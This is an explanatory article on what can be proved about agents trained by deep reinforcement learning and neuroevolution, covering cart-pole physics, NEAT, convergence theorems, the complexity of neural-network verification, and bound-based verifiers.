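# What can be guaranteed about the behaviour of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning and neuroevolution

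## The agents, how they are trained, and what a guarantee is

Deep reinforcement learning and neuroevolution are methods for producing agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their situation and act. In both, a neural network picks the actions. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and it may have five of them or many millions. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on the task, scores the result, and keeps changing the network in ways that tend to raise the score. People have used these methods to balance poles, play video games, make robots walk, and steer simulated aircraft away from one another.

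Training produces a network and a score. A reviewer cannot point to a line of code in the network as the reason a robot stops before a wall. This is mostly fine for a video game but not for a robot arm working beside a person, because an agent with a high average score over test runs can still cause a rare disaster that none of those runs encountered. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives this as the reason for wanting proofs, since testing alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions.

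### The cart-pole

Both fields have long used the same small test problem. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a track, and the agent can keep the pole upright only by pushing the cart left or right. A standard version today is *Cart Pole* in Gymnasium, an open-source library of training tasks. It follows the problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson described in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (1983).

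The simulated cart, pole and track are the environment. Its state is four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇. At each step the agent receives these numbers and pushes the cart left or right, always with the same force. The environment then computes the next state and gives a reward of 1. An episode is one run. It starts with each of the four numbers at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward in the episode, so the highest possible return is 500. Training produces a policy, which is the function that maps the four numbers to a push.

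The physics fits in three lines. Write F for the push, m for the pole's mass, M for the mass of cart and pole together, l for half the pole's length and g for gravity:

u = (F + m l θ̇² sin θ) / M

θ̈ = (g sin θ − u cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m cos²θ / M))

ẍ = u − m l θ̈ cos θ / M

At each step the simulator adds velocity times the step length to each position, and acceleration times the step length to each velocity. *package fehu*, an OCaml port whose parameters match Gymnasium's, uses a cart of mass 1.0, a pole of mass 0.1 and half-length 0.5, a pushing force of 10 and a step of 0.02 seconds. A perfect episode therefore lasts ten simulated seconds. An agent that always pushed right would fail after about nine steps.

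The score depends on a reward rule that someone chooses. Gymnasium offers a second rule for this task, which gives 0 for every step and −1 for the step on which the pole falls. Under that rule, a policy that drops the pole at step 12 and one that drops it at step 499 both score −1, whereas the usual rule gives them 12 and 499. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, use pole balancing to show a third option, the discounted return, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives. A late fall is then penalised less than an early one. These choices don't change the cart or the pole, but they change how policies rank, and training relies only on that ranking.

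### Training by reward and gradient

Deep reinforcement learning runs a loop: act, collect reward, adjust weights. "Deep" just means that the network has several layers. In one common form the network outputs a probability for each action, say 0.6 for right and 0.4 for left, and the program draws the actual push at random from those odds. It plays some episodes this way and records every state, action and reward. Then it changes the weights w by

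Δw = α Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the reward collected from that step to the end of the episode, ∇ is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable, and α is a small step size. The update makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In the cart-pole every Gₜ is positive, so the formula raises the probability of every action taken, though it raises good pushes more than bad ones. Practical versions first subtract an average from Gₜ, so that worse-than-average actions become less likely.

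In another common form, the network learns to estimate the future return of each action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, the agent takes some actions at random, which keeps it from settling too early on whatever looked good first.

Either way, the network's behaviour determines the data it trains on. A policy that happens to drift right early on will mostly visit states on the right-hand side of the track, and its next adjustment will be based on those states.

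### Training by mutation and selection

Neuroevolution doesn't use the gradient. It keeps a population of networks, runs each one on the task, uses its return as its fitness, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the fitter networks. In *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of their textbook, Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025) point out that such a method needs only the total reward at the end of the episode, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward signal at every step. Neuroevolution therefore suits tasks where the only information is whether the agent won.

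*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the best-known method that evolves a network's wiring along with its weights.

NEAT starts with the smallest possible networks, which connect inputs directly to outputs with random weights. For the cart-pole, each network would have four inputs, one constant input and one output, so five weights. The policy is then a rule of the form "push right when w₁x + w₂ẋ + w₃θ + w₄θ̇ + b is above zero".

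The program then mutates the networks. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, a network had an 80% chance of having its weights mutated, in which case each weight had a 90% chance of a small change and a 10% chance of being replaced with a random value. Mutation could also add structure. With populations of 150, there was a 5% chance of adding a connection between two unconnected nodes and a 3% chance of adding a node. To add a node, the program splits an existing connection. It switches off the old connection, gives the link into the new node a weight of 1, and gives the link out of it the old weight. The network then computes nearly the same thing as before, and later mutations can use the extra node.

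NEAT also combines parents. Suppose two networks compute the same function with the same three hidden nodes, stored in the order A, B, C in one and C, B, A in the other. A child that takes its first two nodes from the second network and its last from the first gets C, B, C and loses A. To avoid this, NEAT gives each new connection the next number from a global counter, called its innovation number, which the connection keeps in all descendants. When NEAT combines two networks, it matches their connections by number and takes each matching connection from either parent at random. If only one parent has a connection, the child inherits it only if that parent is the fitter one.

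The last ingredient is speciation. A new node or connection usually makes a network worse before it makes it better, so plain selection would kill it within a generation or so. NEAT measures how far apart two networks are by

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where D and E count the connections that only one of the two has (D those within the range of the other's innovation numbers, E those beyond it), N is the number of connections in the larger network, W is the average weight difference on the shared connections, and the c's are constants. Networks within a threshold distance of a species' representative join that species, and the program divides each member's fitness by the size of its species. A newcomer with odd wiring then competes mainly with its own kind for a while.

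Stanley and Miikkulainen tested whether NEAT needed all its components by removing some of them, on a harder task of balancing two poles of different lengths on one cart. Full NEAT needed to try 3,600 networks on average to find a solution. When the networks had a fixed structure with ten hidden nodes, NEAT failed in 80% of runs.

They then removed the velocity inputs, so the network had to work out from memory how fast things were moving. NEAT again needed the fewest trial networks, 33,184 on average against 169,466 and 840,000 for two rival methods. To count as a solution, a network had to keep both poles up for 100,000 steps, about half an hour of simulated time, and then for 1,000 steps from at least 200 of 625 other starting states. NEAT's solutions managed 286 on average, which means they typically failed from more than half of those states. The rival methods generalised about equally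 well. Any fixed threshold would have served the experiment's purpose, which was to compare how fast the methods search. "Solved" in this literature means that a search found a network that met the threshold, and readers would be misled if they took it to mean that the network is reliable.

### Evolution strategies and open-ended search

Evolution strategies keep the wiring fixed and move a single set of weights w. The program draws n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ, runs the network with weights w + σεᵢ for each of them, where σ sets the size of the disturbance, and records the fitness Fᵢ. Then it updates

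w ← w + (α / nσ) Σᵢ Fᵢ εᵢ

The better a disturbance scores, the more strongly it moves w in its direction. The sum estimates the direction that increases the score, and computing it doesn't require differentiating the network or the environment.

A single run is a noisy measure of fitness, so selection favours lucky policies as well as good ones. Risi and colleagues show this on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses randomly generated terrain. The task counts as solved when a policy averages over 300 points across 100 consecutive random trials. With one trial per candidate, weak policies that were given easy terrain survived to the next generation, and the best agent later averaged only about 220 to 230. When fitness was the average of 16 trials, the final policy passed 300, but this required sixteen times as much simulation. A policy that averages over 300 can still fall in some trials.

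Open-ended search drops the fixed goal. Novelty search scores a network by how different its behaviour is from behaviours already in an archive. For a maze robot, the difference might be the distance between where it ended up and where earlier robots ended up. This can help when a goal-based score is deceptive. If the way to the exit first leads away from it, a program that rewards closeness to the exit will discard the robots that were on the right path. Quality-diversity methods sort behaviours into many kinds and bring the score back to choose the best performer of each, so the result is a collection of policies. A guarantee then has to apply to whichever policy somebody picks from the collection and uses, since the search as a whole had no single target for the policies to meet.

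### Where chance enters

All of these methods use random numbers, starting with the initial weights. Reinforcement learning samples actions to explore, and evolutionary methods sample mutations, disturbances and parents. The environment adds more randomness, which comes only from the starting state in the cart-pole and from the whole terrain in the walker.

A programmer can control most of this randomness with a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* describes how to pass a seed to an environment when resetting it. With the same seeds, the same program should repeat the same run.

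Parallel hardware can make repeated runs of the same training program produce different agents. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit. When thousands of additions run at once and finish in varying order, the sum may vary slightly from run to run. That small difference can change a close decision from left to right, after which the agent visits different states, trains on different data and ends with different weights. Some software settings force a fixed order, but they usually slow training down.

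### Two questions that people run together

Predicting what training will produce is a different problem from predicting what a frozen policy, one whose weights and structure no longer change, will do. Training by random trial and error doesn't imply that nobody can know how the resulting agent will behave, though people often assume it does. If a committee chose between ten bridge designs by rolling a die, an engineer could still calculate the loads on the bridge that got built.

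The score a training run reaches is often easier to predict than the network it produces. Stanley and Miikkulainen ran NEAT 100 times on XOR, a small logic problem that needs at least one hidden node. All 100 runs succeeded, but only 22 found the smallest possible network. On harder tasks, the scores also differ between runs.

Risi and colleagues write a policy network as y = F(x, W). Once the weights W are frozen, the same input x always gives the same output y, at least on the same hardware and software. Some policies deliberately choose their actions at random, as a good rock-paper-scissors player must, but the probabilities are still a fixed function of the input. Randomness in training affects the frozen network only through the values of its weights.

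A policy whose behaviour is repeatable can still be hard to predict. The five-weight cart-pole policy is about the simplest there is, and anyone can compute by hand what it does in a given state. Predicting whether it keeps the cart on the track for 500 steps is much harder, because each push changes the state that determines the next push, and this repeats 500 times. Running the simulator gives the answer for one starting state, but there are a great many starting states. For larger networks, the worst-case time needed to check even one decision over a whole region of inputs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

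A person can occasionally understand a network by inspecting it. In the two-pole task without velocities, one of NEAT's solutions had a single hidden node with a connection back to itself. Risi and colleagues explain that this network computes how fast the difference between the two pole angles is changing, and so whether the poles are falling towards or away from each other. They see this as a general advantage of small evolved networks, and it surely is one for understanding a design. But explaining why a controller works doesn't establish how far the poles can lean before it stops working.

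### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee about an agent consists of a policy, a model of the environment, and a property, which is a precise statement of what must or must not happen over a stated set of situations. Marzari and colleagues give an example in which an agent follows a fixed policy in a known environment where some states count as collisions. The property is that the agent never reaches a collision state from any starting state in a given set.

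Each part limits how useful the guarantee is. If somebody retrains the policy, or the agent keeps learning in use, the guarantee applies only to the old network. If the real pole is heavier than the one in the equations, the guarantee applies only to the modelled cart. The property may also leave out something people cared about. For example, a policy that holds the pole upright while the cart drifts right at 0.2 metres a second satisfies "no failure within 500 steps" and gets a perfect score of 500, but the cart runs off the track about two seconds later.

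Some properties concern only one decision. For the cart-pole, one such property is that the network outputs "push right" whenever the pole leans right by more than 5° and is still turning right. Checking this requires only the network and the set of inputs, not the physics, so it is much easier than checking a whole run. But it doesn't establish that the pole stays up. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such local checks at every step and still become unsafe over a long run as small errors add up.

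Guarantees about properties over time come in three strengths. One such property is that the pole stays within 12° of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

The strongest form of guarantee covers all cases. For the frozen policy and the equations above, it is that |θ| ≤ 12° and |x| ≤ 2.4 at every step up to 500, from every starting state with all four numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. One starting state that leads to a fall, however unlikely, makes the guarantee false.

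A weaker form limits the probability of failure. For example, when the four starting numbers are drawn uniformly at random from the same range, the chance of leaving the limits within 500 steps is at most 1%. If the evidence is a set of simulated runs, the statement also needs a confidence level, such as 95%, because a bad policy can do well in a sample by chance. Unlike the all-cases form, this form allows some failures and depends on how often each starting state comes up. A user who tends to start the cart near the edge of the range can therefore see failures in more than 1% of runs.

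The remaining form of guarantee leaves the policy unchanged and enforces the property at run time. A shield sits between the network and the cart and replaces any push that would break the property. The shield has to look more than one step ahead, because in this simulator a push changes the velocity first and the angle only a step later. With the pole at 11° and falling outward at 1 radian per second, the next angle is just over 12° whichever way the agent pushes, so blocking only pushes that take the pole past 12° on the next step would not work. The shield instead needs a set K of states, all inside the limits, such that from every state in K at least one of the two pushes leads to a state in K. If the cart starts in K and the shield overrides every push that would leave K, the pole and cart are guaranteed to stay within the limits for as long as the system runs. This holds for any policy,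 including an untrained one.

This guarantee doesn't require looking inside the network, but someone has to compute K from the equations of the cart and show that it has the required property. If the real pole is heavier than the equations assume, a state in K may have no safe push.

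## What theory proves about training and about the limits of checking

All the guarantees described so far start from a finished policy. It would save a lot of work to have a theorem that a training method always produces a policy that behaves well. Somewhat similar theorems exist, and some are decades old, but they mostly cover simpler methods than those now in use, and they establish only that the policy will score highly.

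### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning estimates the future return of each action in each state. In its tabular form, the program keeps one estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of a state s and an action a. When the agent takes action a in state s, gets reward r and arrives in state s′, the program updates that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and α is the step size. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times this maximum.

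Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-learning* that every entry in the algorithm's table of action values converges, with probability 1, to the correct value for an optimal policy. The theorem holds if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards stay within fixed limits, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on.

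The main idea of the proof is that discounting shrinks errors. Suppose every entry in the table is wrong by at most 10, and γ is 0.9. The new target for an entry is a real reward plus 0.9 times an old estimate, so on average it is wrong by at most 9. Repeated updates drive the worst error towards zero, and the decreasing step sizes average out the randomness.

The cart-pole doesn't meet these conditions, since its state is four continuous numbers. Barto, Sutton and Anderson divided the range of states into 162 boxes and treated each box as one state. But two states in the same box can end up in different boxes after the same push, so the next box doesn't depend only on the current box and the action. A table over boxes may still learn to balance the pole, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

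### When a network replaces the table

A neural network does not need the boxes, because it computes its estimates from weights that all states share. An update for one state therefore changes the estimates for others, so the argument that errors shrink no longer holds.

Sutton and Barto's textbook has a tiny example. Two states have estimated values w and 2w, with a single weight w. The first state leads to the second, and the reward is zero. Updating on that step alone changes w to

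w + α (γ · 2w − w) = w (1 + α(2γ − 1))

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at 1, it exceeds 11,000 after a hundred updates, although the correct value is 0. Each update raises the first estimate toward the second, but also raises the second by twice as much.

This example is somewhat artificial because it never updates on the second state. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives one without that flaw. Sutton and Barto's version has seven states and eight weights, every reward is zero, and setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right answer. The program updates on all seven states equally often, yet the weights grow without limit. The problem is that the data come from a different policy than the one whose values the program is estimating, which is also how Q-learning normally works.

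*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that the method converges if the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features and the data come from the policy being evaluated. In the simplest version of the method, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve, so for γ = 0.99 the bound allows an error a hundred times the smallest. The paper also gives a three-state example in which the estimates are a nonlinear function of the weight, as in a neural network, and the method diverges even on data from the right policy.

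These counterexamples show that the tabular theorem can't serve as a guarantee for a network. They don't show that deep Q-learning usually diverges, and plenty of training runs succeed, helped by tricks such as computing the targets from an older copy of the network. Methods that follow the gradient of the return directly have a weaker guarantee, which is that the gradient tends to zero under smoothness conditions and with suitable step sizes. That only means training settles where small changes no longer help, and the policy there may be poor.

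### Evolution finds the optimum eventually

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Rudolph, 1994) covers algorithms that evolve strings of bits, which could encode a network's weights. It proves that if such an algorithm always keeps the best string it has found, and mutation can turn any string into any other, the probability that it has found the best possible string tends to 1 as it runs longer. Without the first condition, known as elitism, the algorithm can find the optimum and lose it again.

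To prove this, let δ be the smallest probability, over all possible current populations, that the next generation contains an optimal string. The probability of not having found one after t generations is at most (1 − δ)ᵗ, which tends to zero. Elitism keeps the optimal string once the search finds it.

The limitation is that δ can be extremely small. The five-weight cart-pole policy with 16 bits per weight has 80 bits in all. If only one string is optimal and mutation flips each bit with probability 1/2, every child is a random string that matches the optimum with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, so the expected wait is about 10²⁴ children. If mutation flips each bit with probability 1% and the parent has every bit wrong, the chance is 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Real searches usually do far better because mutating a partly right network is a good way to find a better one. The proof doesn't use this, so it applies equally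 to a program that guesses at random and remembers its best guess.

NEAT doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Its networks can grow without limit, so the set of candidates isn't finite. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's experiments, the best network in a species survived unchanged only if the species had more than five members. Where fitness is noisy, the network with the best score may have scored well by chance.

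Even a method that always reached the highest possible return would guarantee a property only if breaking that property lowered the return. In the cart-pole, many policies score the maximum of 500. One holds the cart nearly still and another rocks it for the whole episode, wearing out the motor, yet these theorems treat the two as equally good. An average return of exactly 500 does imply that the pole stays up for 500 steps with probability 1, but it doesn't rule out damage to the motor, and designers often leave things they care about out of the reward. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, that optimising a reward from experience gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller.

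### Open-ended search and unpredictability

Open-ended search has no final objective, so there is no optimum for it to converge to. Some researchers go further and build unpredictability into the definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be policies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

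- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict than anything so far. The second means that watching for longer helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing random static fails the first condition, because the static holds no more surprises once the observer has learned its statistics. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels give no clue to the next.

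One of their examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The artifacts are its policies at successive points in training. Professionals find its moves improbable, yet they play better against it after studying them. The property depends on the observer, because someone who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in AlphaGo's moves. It can also be temporary. Hughes and colleagues estimate that novelty levels off after about a month of training for AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants.

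Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build a safety argument on this definition. They argue that if there is always a less predictable artifact to come, nobody at time t can foresee whether everything the system later produces will be safe. They call an artifact acceptable if the harm that an observer at time t expects from it is below some threshold. An early artifact can pass while a later one fails, so they conclude that a single check at deployment can't establish the safety of such systems, which has to be tracked over time. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is easier in this respect because a fixed reward at least gives a reason to expect high-reward behaviour. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had earlier asked whether anyone can predictably control the creativity of open-ended systems.

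The argument is right about the sequence, but somebody who wants to use policy number 5,000 can freeze it and check it, even if nobody could have predicted it at policy number 10. The novelty condition compares predictions made before an artifact exists, whereas a checker already has the weights. Novelty also doesn't imply harm, because nothing in the definition relates ℓ to R. For example, a walking robot may be safe even if nobody expected its gait.

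This reply has limits too. It applies only to a frozen network, and Sheth and colleagues are mainly worried about agents built on language models that keep changing while people use them. It also requires a property to check. If somebody wrote the list of forbidden behaviours with earlier policies in mind, a new policy may do damage in a way that isn't on the list, and a proof that it avoids everything on the list won't rule that out. Open-ended search is unpredictable, which makes it harder to decide what to check, but the check itself is no harder than for any other network of the same size and kind.

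### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Such a problem is called undecidable. This result does not by itself rule out verifying a neural network, because it concerns methods that must work for every program.

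Rice's theorem is about all programs, including ones that may run forever. A feedforward network, in which signals pass from inputs to outputs without loops, always finishes after a fixed number of additions and multiplications. On a real computer it also has finitely many possible inputs. A cart-pole network that takes four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so a program could in principle check a property of a single decision by trying them all. At a billion a second, this would take about 10²² years. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out verifying such a network, and the obstacle is the computing time.

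### Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The basic question in checking a network is whether any input in an allowed set produces an output in a forbidden set. For ReLU networks this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems where a yes answer always has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. No known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

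Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated this result for ReLU networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

The hardness half translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms. Take

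(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

and give the network one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 when all three are 0 and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the three clauses, so its output is 3 exactly when the choice satisfies all of them. If only B is true, the last clause fails and the output is 2. If B and C are both true, it is 3.

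There is one gap left, since a network's inputs can also be fractions such as 0.4. For each input x, the construction therefore adds an extra output

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. (The corresponding part of the original proof let through every value in between.) Now ask whether some input makes the main output 3 and all the extra outputs 0. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Since the network is about as large as the puzzle, a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

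The other half, membership in NP, follows because each ReLU is either on or off. Given a guess of which are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, quickly determines whether a forbidden output is possible.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights can only be zero, one positive number or one negative number. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A small evolved network with ten ReLUs has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 on/off patterns, and a laptop can test them all, but a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to about 10⁹⁰.

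NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case. Many networks and properties are much easier to check, and verifiers exploit this. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A verifier can be both, but if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, it cannot also be fast on every problem. The scoring in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reflects this trade-off. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer.

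### Counting the violations

If two policies both violate a property somewhere, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show an engineer which one violates it more often. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, where #P is the class of counting versions of NP problems. The 3-SAT construction helps explain why counting is so hard. Each 3-SAT solution corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violations also counts the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

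An approximate count takes much less computation than an exact one. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues offer a randomised method that bounds the true count with a stated probability. Such an estimate is enough to rank two bad policies, but it usually can't distinguish a policy with no violations from one with a handful, and a guarantee over all cases depends on that distinction.

### Sigmoid networks and an open problem of Tarski's

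NEAT's networks typically use a sigmoid instead of a ReLU. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function, eˣ/(eˣ + 1) in its standard form, with no on and off states to enumerate. Nobody knows whether exact verification of deep sigmoid networks is decidable.

Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. His question of whether this remains true when eˣ is also allowed has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is decidable for networks that may use four activation functions (ReLU, the sigmoid, the similar function tanh, and a rare one called NLReLU) if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

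One direction is easy. A verifier can replace "y is the sigmoid of x" with the equation (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, so any procedure for Tarski's problem would also verify the network. The other direction builds logarithms out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

where σ is the sigmoid and NLReLU(x) is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a formula that has logarithms and addition can also express products, and the rest follows from there. This direction needs NLReLU, which hardly anyone uses. For ordinary sigmoid networks, then, a yes to Tarski's problem would give a verifier, but a no wouldn't rule one out.

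*Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. The five-weight cart-pole policy is an even simpler case, because its output is above one half exactly when a weighted sum is above zero.

For larger networks, the open problem matters less in practice than it sounds. Suppose the property is that the output stays below zero over a bounded region. A program can divide the region into ever smaller boxes and compute an upper limit on the output in each. If the highest output is −0.01, all the limits eventually fall below zero, which proves the property. If it is +0.01, the program eventually tests a point that breaks the property. The program can run forever only if the highest output is exactly zero. An engineer can avoid this by allowing a small tolerance around zero within which either answer is acceptable.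 Isac and colleagues report from earlier work that the problem with such a tolerance is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

### Loops bring undecidability back

Recurrent networks feed some of their values back in at the next step, which gives them memory. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any computer program by storing unlimited memory in the digits of its values. A general method for determining whether such a network will ever do a given thing would therefore also determine whether any program ever stops, which is undecidable.

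The proof requires unlimited numerical precision and unlimited time. For a fixed number of steps, a verifier can unroll the network into a feedforward one with a copy for each step. Over 500 steps, for example, NEAT's two-pole controller with a single self-connected hidden node becomes a chain of 500 copies of that node. Verifying the unrolled network is decidable in the same sense as before, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

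A feedforward policy forms a loop with its environment, since each action affects the next observation. The cart-pole and its controller are a hybrid system, one that combines continuous motion with sudden switches, here between pushing left and pushing right. Kresse and colleagues note that computing exactly which states a hybrid system can reach is undecidable for sufficiently general classes of systems. This is because a continuous quantity can encode a program's memory, and the switches can carry out its instructions.

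Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for every system, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. A verifier can compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every state the system can reach and perhaps some that it can't. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state. The proof covers unlimited time if every state that can follow from a state in the set is also in the set, because the system can then never leave it. Such a set serves the same purpose as the shield's set K.

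## Proofs about a single decision of a trained network

Software can now prove many single-decision properties within seconds for networks the size of a typical controller, because these properties don't depend on what happens after the network acts.

### The query

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. It either reports that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output or returns a counterexample, which is an input that does. If it runs out of time, it reports nothing useful.

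The input set is usually a box, meaning a range for each input. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that reads distances from a laser sensor and chooses between forward, left and right. The box contains every set of readings that sensor noise could produce when an obstacle is straight ahead, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "forward" gets the highest score.

For the five-weight cart-pole policy, a person can answer such a query by hand. Suppose the policy pushes right when 0.1x + 0.3ẋ + 5θ + θ̇ is above zero, with angles in radians. The property to check is that it pushes right whenever the pole leans right by at least 5° and is still turning right. The sum is lowest when each input is at whichever end of its range lowers it. If the cart stays within 1 unit of the centre and moves at no more than 1 unit a second, the lowest value is −0.1 − 0.3 + 0.436 + 0 = 0.036,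 so the property holds. If the cart can be anywhere on the track and move at up to 2 units a second, the lowest value is about −0.4, and the property fails when the cart is at the far left and moving left. Whether pushing left is a mistake there depends on what happens next, which the query doesn't cover.

This shortcut works because the sum is linear. With hidden nodes, the input that lowers one node's value may raise another's, so the verifier has to find the worst combination.

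### Exact search

Exact methods search through the on/off patterns of the ReLUs, since the network is linear within each pattern. One kind uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), a technique for solving sets of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver assumes that a certain ReLU is on, derives the consequences, and adds further assumptions until it finds a counterexample or a contradiction. It records the assumptions that led to each contradiction so that it never tries that combination again.

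The other kind uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and write h for its output. The program adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and the conditions

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·d,  h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

These constraints force h = z when d is 1 and h = 0 when d is 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the input that comes closest to breaking the property. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, notes that this method gives exact answers for ReLU networks but is often too slow for networks of a reasonable size.

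### Bounds instead of patterns

Most current tools avoid much of this search by computing limits on the output. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden nodes h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. The output is always 0, and the property to prove is that y stays below 0.3.

Interval bounds give a range of possible values for each node in turn. Both hidden nodes lie in [0, 1], so y lies between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or in [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation allows one of h₁ and h₂ to be 1 while the other is 0, although they are always equal.

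A verifier can fix this by cutting the input range into smaller pieces. With four equal pieces, each hidden node varies by at most 0.25 within a piece, so y lies in [−0.25, 0.25] in all of them, which proves the property. If the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.3, the proof would take more than a hundred pieces. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into four gives 1,024 boxes, and the approach is infeasible for an image with thousands of inputs.

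Linear relaxation tracks how each node depends on the input x by bounding the node between two linear functions of x. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is exactly x, so the upper and lower bounds on y are both x − x = 0. This proves the property without any cutting.

When a ReLU's input can be negative or positive, the linear limits are no longer exact. Let x run from −1 to 1. ReLU(x) then lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any α between 0 and 1. This gives

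y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

The limit on y is 1 when α = 0, which is no better than intervals give, but drops to ½ when α = ½. Some tools therefore adjust α to tighten the result. Any α in the allowed range gives a valid limit, so a bad choice makes a proof harder to find but not invalid.

An upper bound of ½ doesn't prove that y stays below 0.3. The verifier can finish the proof by branch and bound, in which it computes bounds, sets aside the cases they settle, splits the others and repeats. Here it can split at x = 0. Both nodes are 0 when x is negative and equal x when x is positive, so y is 0 in either case. In larger networks the verifier can split the range of an input or split on whether a ReLU is on.

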